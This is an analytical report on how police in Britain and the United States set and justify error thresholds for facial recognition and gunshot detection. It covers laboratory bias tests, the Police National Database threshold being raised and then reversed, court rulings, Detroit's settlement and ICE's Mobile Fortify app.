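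That conclusion depends on the laboratory's definition of "equitable", under which a system passes if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Differences are less likely to reach significance when a test has fewer volunteers, so a small test is easier to pass. The same applies to missed matches. At 0.60 the software recognised 83 per cent of Black women on the watchlist and 91 per cent of Asian women. The gap between Black women and everyone else had a p-value of 0.051, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5.1 per cent of the time. The laboratory's cut-off was 5 per cent, so the gap did not count as significant.

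Peter Fussey, who observed the early London trials, has argued that the research did not assess false matches at 0.64, the setting the Metropolitan Police now uses. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* points out in response that the report does cover 0.64 and records no false matches there. Both points have some merit. By the laboratory's scaling, 4,000 walks against 178,000 photographs are equivalent to about 71,000 walks against a list of 10,000. The force has since reported about one false alert per 300,000 faces in live use at 0.64, so the laboratory's test would most likely find none, even if the rare errors fell mainly on one group.

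Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how technology affects society, made a broader objection to a parliamentary committee. He called the tests "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A force that updates its software cannot assume the table still applies.

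### London, South Wales and Essex

The Metropolitan Police, Britain's largest force, used a threshold of 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024. Mansfield identifies 0.6 as the default for the force's NeoFace software. Holgate and Farbey record that the force used 0.62 from 11 to 23 July 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 eliminated the remaining false matches but increased the share of wanted people the software missed from 15 to 21 per cent.

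The judges listed these dates but did not record who ordered the changes or why. The force had decided in March 2024 to review its policy, and in May it faced a legal claim over a mistaken identification. Those events may have encouraged a stricter setting, but the timing alone does not prove it. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives the force's settings as a "minimum of 0.6, typically 0.64", so the force could return to the old threshold without breaking its own rule.

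South Wales Police, which took part in the same tests, allows a lower threshold only with a written rationale. Officers can still choose a laxer threshold, but this leaves a record of who did so and why. These settings all apply to live cameras, while searches of the national police database use a separate system with its own threshold.

Essex Police bought its software from Corsight, whose scores are on a different scale from NEC's. A facial recognition program converts each face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and then calculates how similar two templates are. The College of Policing notes that templates are proprietary to each algorithm, and a force that changes its algorithm has to generate new ones from the original photographs. Similarity scores are also specific to each product, so a score of 0.6 from NEC has no fixed equivalent on Corsight's scale.

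The two laboratory evaluations show that a setting of 0.60 in NEC's software is not equivalent to 60 in Corsight's. On the same footage, with watchlists of almost the same size, NEC's software at 0.60 wrongly matched at least 0.25 per cent of volunteers, while Corsight's at 60 wrongly matched 0.05 per cent. Corsight's setting of 55 is a closer counterpart, since it recognised 89 per cent of wanted faces, as NEC's software did at 0.60 with the relaxed controls. The false match rates at those settings still differed, at 0.17 per cent for Corsight and 0.30 per cent for NEC.

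The effect of raising the threshold also differs between systems. The National Physical Laboratory found that raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved its false alerts, whereas NEC's false matches more than halved when its threshold rose from 0.56 to 0.58. A senior responsible officer therefore cannot tell from the settings whether another force is stricter, and has to compare the errors the two systems make on the same footage and watchlist.

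The laboratory reports that some police deployments have used Corsight at a threshold of 55, without naming the forces. Its verdict on the software's fairness also depended on the size of the watchlist, because it compared the false alert rate for each ethnic group with the College's figure of 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the software failed with 18,000 faces on the list but passed with 1,800, because the expected rate for Black women fell to about 1 in 3,700. Black women were still more likely than others to trigger a false alert, but the laboratory considered the risk too small to matter.

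An equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists results from a US Department of Homeland Security study that the supplier provided during procurement, an internal review of a false alert in October 2024, and tests by the University of Cambridge. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, an audit by the data protection regulator revealed that the force had suspended its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

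Wilding and Booth report that a study found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. That does not necessarily mean Black people faced more false alerts. Software can also recognise wanted people from one group more reliably, so that the police catch a larger share of them. A guideline on false alerts does not address that kind of inequality. The National Physical Laboratory found such a difference in Corsight's software at a very low threshold of 40, where it recognised 97 per cent of Black volunteers on the watchlist and 94 per cent of white ones. At 55 the difference was no longer statistically significant. By 20 March 2026 Essex Police were preparing to use the cameras again after a software update and a revision of their policies, according to *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026), a post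 by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the cameras.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

The Metropolitan Police's annual report for 2025 covers 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. Ten people were falsely flagged, which gives the error rate of 0.0003 per cent that the force publicised. The College's guideline would have allowed about 3,000 false alerts, or 0.1 per cent of three million.

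| | What the force reported | What the guideline would allow |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts in the year | 10 | about 3,000 |
| False alert rate | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| False alerts per deployment | 1 in every 20 deployments | about 15 in each deployment |
| Share of alerts that were wrong | 0.5% | about 59%, with the same number of correct alerts |

The force's false discovery rate was thus about 0.5 per cent, or one wrong alert in 208. If it had given as many false alerts as the guideline allows, most of its alerts would have been wrong, and officers would have had good reason to distrust each one. The guideline's limit is some 300 times looser than the force's actual performance, so it has no practical effect. The force keeps false alerts low through its own choice of threshold, which it could change.

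The cameras led to 962 arrests, so 54 per cent of the alerts did not end in one. Big Brother Watch told BBC News that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is compatible with the force's figures, because the watchlists also include people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop only to check that they are complying. An alert for such a person is a correct match even if the officer finds nothing wrong, so whether it justified the stop depends on who should be on the watchlist.

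The stricter threshold seems to have reduced false alerts. From 1 January to 10 September 2024, when the force mostly used 0.6, its cameras gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 per cent of alerts were wrong. In the following year, at 0.64, the rate of false alerts per face was roughly a ninth as high. The locations and watchlists also changed, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

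Even the earlier figure was better than the laboratory's forecast of about 1 in 6,000 at 0.6. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* makes the same comparison. But the two rates rest on different evidence, because the laboratory knew who its volunteers were, while on the street the police themselves decide which alerts were false.

Of the ten people wrongly flagged, four were not stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Nobody was arrested because of a false alert. Eight of the ten were Black, an imbalance that the force described as not statistically significant.

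Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If a quarter were, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. In the 2021 census, 13.5 per cent of Londoners identified as Black. The share may be higher where the police deploy the cameras, but it is hard to establish because the system blurs unmatched faces and immediately deletes their biometric data. Ten alerts can be enough to reveal a lopsided pattern, but not to explain it. The software might confuse Black faces more often, the watchlists might contain more Black people for passers-by to resemble, or the cameras might stand in areas where more Black people live.

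Later figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the same number for the whole of 2025.

### What the courts have decided

Two cases have tested police use of the cameras, and neither led to a limit on errors. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom the force's cameras had probably scanned, argued that the cameras violated his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A public body may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and proportionate, meaning it goes no further than its purpose justifies.

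In 2019 the High Court ruled for the police, holding that the legal framework did not have to specify the "sensitivity settings". In 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on the legal framework, because the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It did not count the lack of specified sensitivity settings as a defect. It also held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty, the obligation on public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never properly checked whether the software was biased, and the manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data. This part of the ruling made independent testing a legal concern for every force that wanted to use the cameras, but the court did not set a minimum level of accuracy for the software.

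Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal said that the effect on someone who was neither on the watchlist nor stopped was negligible, and that it did not carry more weight because many other people were scanned too. That reasoning covers the millions of people who are scanned without triggering an alert, but it does not settle how many people the police may wrongly flag, because being questioned by officers in the street affects a person more than a momentary scan does.

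On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to keep young people away from violence, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The force was then using a match threshold of 0.6. A higher threshold might have prevented the false alert, although relatives can look alike enough to be mismatched at any practical setting. In the laboratory's tests, a pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as high as many genuine matches, while a pair of non-identical twins scored no higher than strangers.

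Thompson brought a claim with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. In December 2024 the parties agreed that Thompson would receive a settlement and the claimants would withdraw their challenge to the policy in force at the time of the stop, so no court ruled on whether that policy was lawful. The case continued against the policy the force had adopted in September 2024, and the police won on 21 April 2026.

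In a narrow challenge, Thompson and Carlo argued that the new policy still left officers so much discretion, particularly over where to deploy the cameras, that their decisions could be arbitrary. They accepted that the police have the power to use the technology. They did not argue that its use was disproportionate, and they raised no issue under the equality duty. The judges stressed that the merits of live facial recognition were not their concern. They therefore did not decide whether the arrests the cameras produce justify a given number of false alerts, or an uneven distribution of them.

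When the judges described the system's accuracy, they were summarising undisputed evidence. They understood from the police that the threshold had always been 0.6 or higher, and that this represented a high degree of accuracy. Neither side referred them to the text of the laboratory's report, and they relied on Chiswick's witness statement, which described the report as finding no statistically significant differences by race or sex. That is correct for false matches at thresholds of 0.6 and above. At 0.56, which the College's guideline would permit, the report found statistically significant differences.

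The ruling is also only a first-instance decision. In *Bridges*, the police won at first instance, but the Court of Appeal later found their rules inadequate.

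## Why did British police raise a face-match threshold and then lower it?

In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that the software they used to search custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, for Black people and for anyone aged 40 or under. They raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that their searches now produced far fewer possible suspects, and the following month the police lowered the threshold again. The public did not learn of this until December 2025.

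### A shared database of 19 million faces

The Police National Database is an intelligence system that pools records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, forces in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and several specialist agencies. Users run about 25,000 facial searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, and software that the Home Office bought from Cognitec looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. Each force chooses the threshold for its own live facial recognition cameras, but the National Police Chiefs' Council could change the database's threshold for all users.

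If the software matches a submitted picture to the wrong custody photograph, the person in that photograph may become a suspect. Many people in the custody photographs have no conviction. Wilding and Milmo's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that the searchable images include large numbers of people who were never charged. Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in February 2023 that the police were unlawfully holding "probably several million" images, according to Computer Weekly.

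### The laboratory's test

The Home Office had earlier signs of a problem. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that its own tests in 2022, after a software upgrade, found seven times as many correct matches as before but also more false positives for women than for men. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned a fuller test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

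The laboratory reused photographs of 401 people recruited for its study of the NEC software and searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the person's photograph was in the database and the software being tested should have returned it. In another 3,914, it was not, so anyone the software returned was a false match.

When the laboratory set no threshold, the right photograph ranked first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold the software always returns somebody, even if the person searched for has never been in custody. The threshold is meant to leave the list empty in such cases. The table shows the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, and then the share that returned a false match for a person who was not.

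| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
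| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The differences by sex, ethnicity and age were all statistically significant at 0.80 but too small to assess at 0.85. But at 0.90, the strictest setting, the software found 98 per cent of the Asian people who were in the database and only 87 per cent of the Black people.

Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from a threshold of 0.80, where the 0.1 per cent rate for white women amounts to about one false match in roughly 800 searches, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The ratio is about 12 at 0.75 and about five at 0.70, although far more people in both groups are wrongly matched at those thresholds.

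The ratio would probably also be smaller in the real database. The laboratory used equal numbers of custody images from each group, and most false matches are with someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. If the police database has the same mix as the arrest figures the laboratory cites, it holds about 2.5 million images of white women, more than 80 times as many as the test, but about 190,000 of Black women, about six times as many. False matches would therefore increase for everyone, but most steeply for white people.

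The laboratory does not name the threshold that police used, but the Home Office states that "at the operational setting" the software returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches when the right person is in the database. In the table, that is true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The operational setting was therefore probably one at which the laboratory found large differences between groups. The 99 per cent figure does not measure how many of the suggested matches are right, because it excludes searches for people who are not in the database.

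### Who knew, and when

*Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones, gives the dates when the Home Office and its ministers learned of the bias. The dates of the threshold decisions come from police chiefs' council documents that journalists saw.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares draft findings of bias with the Home Office |
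| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their council orders a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | The police abandon the higher threshold, and Home Office ministers first learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the laboratory's report |
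| The following week | Journalists reveal that the police had raised the threshold and lowered it again |

According to the council's documents, the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent under the higher threshold. The documents say the change significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". Wilding and Boffey write that the council raised the threshold, but do not name who approved lowering it again. Ministers learned of the bias in the same month, but Jones's answer does not mention the threshold, so it does not show whether they knew of the decision or had any part in it.

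Police leaders did not become more cautious about the system afterwards. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes a push for more searches in 2025, after forces had run about 250,000 in a year.

When the Home Office published the test, it said it had acted on the findings, citing a replacement algorithm, reissued guidance and updated equality assessments. It did not mention that the police had already tried a stricter threshold and abandoned it. The Home Office and the council have both refused to disclose the current threshold.

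The regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout this period. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office earlier. The *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of police and crime commissioners, who are elected to hold forces to account, said the police had used the technology without adequate safeguards and had kept its failures from the communities affected.

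### Do human checks make the threshold less important?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software only suggests possible matches. A trained operator compares the returned photographs with the submitted picture, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. Both must treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence and look for evidence to support it. If these checks work, a false match takes a few minutes of an operator's time, and a low threshold does little harm.

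The laboratory's test can neither confirm nor refute this, because it measured only the software. The best evidence for the defence is that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, according to the council's documents. Preston and colleagues also knew of no one who had been harmed, though they attributed this to "luck". But a force can report only the mistakes it notices, and nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

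A lower threshold also gives checkers more work. At 25,000 searches a month, they have about 14,000 candidate lists to examine if 56 per cent of searches return one, compared with 3,500 if 14 per cent do. Peter Fussey, who observed the London camera trials, told Wilding and Boffey that incorrect matches divert police resources as well as affecting the people wrongly identified.

### How many of the lost matches were correct?

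The police also argue that a missed match can leave a crime unsolved. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect took about 14 days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it. That is a good reason to have the technology, but it doesn't show which threshold to use, which was the subject of the October 2024 decision.

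Of every 100 searches, 56 returned a list of possible matches at the old threshold and 14 did at the stricter one. These figures don't show how many of the 42 lists lost at the stricter threshold contained the right person. If none did, the change only spared officers wasted work, but if all did, it hid most of the suspects the system could have found.

The laboratory's figures suggest that most of the lost matches were wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false matches and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. But the test photographs were generally sharp and well posed, and police often have only a poor CCTV still. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score, so a stricter threshold will lose more correct matches in real searches than it did in the laboratory. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust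 the threshold to the quality of their images.

The police could measure how often the higher threshold removed the right photograph by rerunning searches from old cases, in which they had firmly established the person's identity, at both thresholds. The published extracts from the council's documents contain no such count, only the fall in results and the forces' complaints. Police Scotland has a similar gap in its data. FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that an official review told the force to collect better data on whether its image searches are effective.

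Without that evidence, the police knew that the lower threshold increased bias but did not know how many crimes it helped to solve. Fussey said the episode raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases", and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties organisation, objected that police forces had been setting the terms for too long. The equality duty requires public bodies to consider such effects, though not necessarily to eliminate them. South Wales Police breached it in the *Bridges* case by never properly checking its software for bias. When they lowered the threshold, the police had the results of a bias check and a setting that reduced the problem, so they would have to justify giving up that setting.

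### New software and an inspection

Old software may have caused much of the conflict between reducing bias and generating leads. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec said that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. With a better algorithm, the police can remove more false matches without losing as many suspects.

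The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia, for a new national matching service, and the laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm on the same photographs. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and made no false matches for any group. This is a clear improvement on Cognitec's software, but the test was too easy to show where the new algorithm starts to fail. Matching blurred pictures and searching a database 100 times as large will be harder. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. Someone will still have to choose a threshold for the new software, and the Home Office says the laboratory's findings will inform that choice.

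The government also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to examine retrospective facial recognition. In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that the inspectors would consider whether the searches had led, or had probably led, to wrongful arrests.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. Officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match and made too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. They had also kept custody images they should have deleted. These findings weaken the claim that human checks make a low threshold safe, and the missing records make the absence of reported wrongful arrests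 less reassuring. CaraComp's summary does not include how often the failures occurred or how many people, if any, the police wrongly arrested.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026. Of these, 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, compared with 56 per cent before police raised the threshold in 2024. The two figures may not cover the same systems, but 74 per cent is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

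On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026). The government intends to create an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. An earlier consultation had suggested that such a body could set standards of scientific validity, which might give someone outside the police a say in the threshold for the first time.

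## Who sets the limit when American police buy a system from a vendor?

No federal law caps how often a local police force's software may be wrong, and American police have no equivalent of the College of Policing's guideline of one false alert per thousand passers-by. Several parties share the decision instead. The vendor ships the software with default settings and may recommend others or guarantee a level of performance. The police department chooses the settings it uses and writes the rules for its officers. The city council pays for the system and can forbid it, as San Francisco's did with facial recognition in 2019. Judges usually become involved only after an arrest.

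### Searches that always return a face

An American police department can set its face search to return a fixed number of pictures, such as the fifty with the highest scores, without setting a minimum score. The list is then never empty, as with the British database when the laboratory set no threshold.

The system under that arrangement has a false positive rate that nobody chose. Every search for a person who is not in the database produces false candidates, so the rate for those searches is 100 per cent. If the database holds one picture of the person, at least 49 of the fifty candidates are wrong. A bigger database also puts closer look-alikes at the top of the list, and these are harder to reject by eye.

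Amazon's Rekognition, a cloud service police could rent, did offer a similarity threshold. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs at the default setting of 80 per cent, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold to at least 99 per cent, and reported no false matches at 99 per cent in its own test against more than 850,000 faces.

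Customers were free to ignore Amazon's recommendation. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police user of Rekognition, told Gizmodo in January 2019 that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. The Washington Post reported that April that the county's deputies received five possible matches for every search, however low the confidence scores were. One sheriff's office is weak evidence of what other departments did, but it shows that a vendor's recommendation has little effect when the customer can override it. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

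### A guarantee that ignores false alarms

A contract can hold a vendor to a figure, but only for the errors it covers. ShotSpotter, made by the Californian company SoundThinking, uses microphones in the street to detect gunfire. Software filters out sounds that are probably fireworks or helicopters. Company employees then listen to the remaining sounds and decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The vendor's staff therefore decide how likely it must be that a sound was gunfire before officers are sent.

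In 2017, ShotSpotter guaranteed its customers 80 per cent accuracy. Paul Greene, one of its forensic experts, testified in a San Francisco court that year that the sales and marketing department had put the guarantee together, "not our engineers", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. VICE Media later cited this testimony, and ShotSpotter sued for defamation. In its 2021 complaint, the company replied that marketing staff had set only the minimum promised to customers, who pay less if the system falls short, and had no part in measuring actual accuracy. The distinction is fair, but it also means that sales and marketing staff set the accuracy figure that affects what customers pay.

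By then the company had raised the guarantee to 90 per cent. It reported a measured accuracy of 97 per cent for 2019 and 2020, with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Both figures are based on feedback from police customers, so they depend on officers recognising and reporting mistakes.

New York's police added a 90 per cent standard to their contract in 2021. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula, which in plain words is:

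performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings dismissed as other noise)

Under this standard, every alert counts as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so false alarms raise the score. In Manhattan in December 2022, the company sent 143 alerts, failed to detect 10 shootings and dismissed 8 others, for a score of 89 per cent. Nineteen extra alerts about fireworks would have raised it to the target. If the company misses the target in at least two months of a quarter, it owes the police a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough.

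The auditors found that police had confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts as shootings in the months sampled in 2022 and 2023. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not settle the other 771. The false discovery rate that month was between 5 per cent, if all the unsettled alerts were real gunfire, and 87 per cent, if none were. Chicago's inspector general had similarly reported in August 2021 that about 9 per cent of some 50,000 alerts led to evidence of a gun offence.

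SoundThinking (2024) objected that a shooting often leaves no evidence, because gunmen take their weapons with them, revolvers do not eject casings, and witnesses refuse to talk. This is a good reason not to treat 87 per cent as the error rate. But it also undermines the guarantee, because the formula counts a missed shooting only if the police hear about it some other way. SoundThinking cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 per cent of New York's gunfire is not reported to 911. If a quarter of Manhattan's missed shootings came to light that December, the true number was 72 rather than 18. The system would then have detected about 67 per cent of shootings, even if every alert was genuine.

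The police department rejects confirmed shootings as a measure and values the system for its speed. The auditors calculated that in June 2023 officers arrived 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner, on average, after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. In the same month, officers spent about 427 hours on alerts they did not confirm. Whether the faster arrivals justify those hours depends on how much weight false alarms are given relative to missed gunfire, and a standard that leaves out false alarms does not provide that weighting.

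### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A face search using the store's security video flagged the driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that his photograph ranked ninth in the results and that the examiner judged it the best match. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a photo line-up. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours, according to Metro Times. His lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant request and that the city had no facial recognition policy at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

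Detroit's police chief, James Craig, told a public meeting in June 2020 that the software, used without further investigation, would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time, VICE's Motherboard reported. He gave no data for this estimate. The city council still voted that September to extend the contract with the vendor, DataWorks Plus.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and promised to enforce a set of rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lists them in full. Officers may search only still images, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. A shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify. A second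 examiner and a supervisor must both approve any lead. The report to the detective must warn that the lead is not an identification, describe any flaws in the picture, and state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. The detective can then see that a lead may be weak, for instance if the software picked out one photograph of a man but passed over five others.

Before making an arrest, the detective needs independent, reliable evidence and written approval from two commanding officers. A lead combined with a line-up identification is not enough, because the software searches for people who resemble the culprit, and a witness who saw the culprit may well pick out the look-alike. For the same reason, a lead alone no longer justifies putting someone in a line-up. Only witnesses who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up, which would have excluded the contractor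 in Williams's case.

The rules for running a search set no minimum score and do not limit how many candidates it may return. Examiners must record the number of candidates on a form with the warning that any result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database. The settlement restricted what officers may do with the software's results but did not limit its error rate.

Each week the department must tell the Board of Police Commissioners, its civilian overseer, how many searches it ran, for which crimes, and how many produced a lead. It must also report confirmed violations and evaluate the technology once a year. The rules do not require a count of leads that pointed to the wrong person, so the department could comply fully without anyone learning its false discovery rate.

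The settlement also gave the department 180 days to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face-search lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to check whether independent evidence supported each one, and the department had to notify prosecutors where none did. The audit could reveal more wrongful arrests, but not the false leads that detectives dropped before arresting anyone. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the department may not weaken the rules.

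### Is a match only a lead?

American vendors and police departments defend the software much as the Home Office does, by saying that a match is only a lead for a detective to check, but this defence depends on someone checking the match.

In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he alleges in his lawsuit that the department's own policy treated matches only as leads, and that the detective failed to verify his identity. These allegations remain unproven. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also refused the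 detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits. The ruling supports treating a match as only a lead, but it sets no standard for how accurate a lead must be.

Other errors have led to much longer detention. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million.

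CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at "over a dozen" in June 2026. The true number is probably higher, because a case becomes known only if the arrested person discovers that police used a face search. Police paperwork may mention only the witness or the records check that came after the search, and people have little reason to investigate further if prosecutors quietly drop the charges. The count also leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest. Converting it into an error rate would require knowing how many searches American police run.

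### When officers may treat a match as proof

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, does not argue that a match is only a lead. Since May 2025 its officers have had Mobile Fortify, an app that photographs a person's face and sends the picture to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency. The systems return possible matches with names and other personal details. If the face search finds nobody, the officer can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone. People cannot refuse a scan, the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, and officers had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* lists the documents and press reports on the app.

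Jay Stanley of the ACLU quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying ICE officials told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Thompson said they also told it that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is a politician's account of what officials said, and it does not show how often officers act that way. A coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) says its signatories knew of no other American law enforcement agency with such a policy, and that CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

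404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony about a woman whom officers detained in Oregon in 2025. They scanned her face, and the app gave two different names, both wrong.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both ICE and CBP, publishes an *AI Use Case Inventory*. Its January 2026 entry for the app gives no error rate or threshold. According to the entry, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to CBP. The entry lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the appeal process as "in-progress", eight months after officers began using the app. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department generally filled in the missing risk information for its high-impact systems in July 2026, so some of this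 may have changed.

CBP's supplier is NEC, whose software the Metropolitan Police use in London. The force has disclosed its threshold and publishes its false alerts, so an agency can release such figures and still use the technology. For Mobile Fortify, outsiders can only calculate the effects of an assumed error rate. If one scan in a thousand returned the wrong person, 100,000 scans would have produced 100 misidentifications, and an officer who followed the policy Thompson describes could disregard the document that would correct the mistake.

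ICE also plans to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to an internal document (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already have access to one (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). Detroit's rules forbid officers to use facial recognition on phones or to check immigration status. In a city without such rules, an officer might have to corroborate a face match before arresting a robbery suspect, but not before holding someone for ICE.

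## How sure must armed forces be before they strike?

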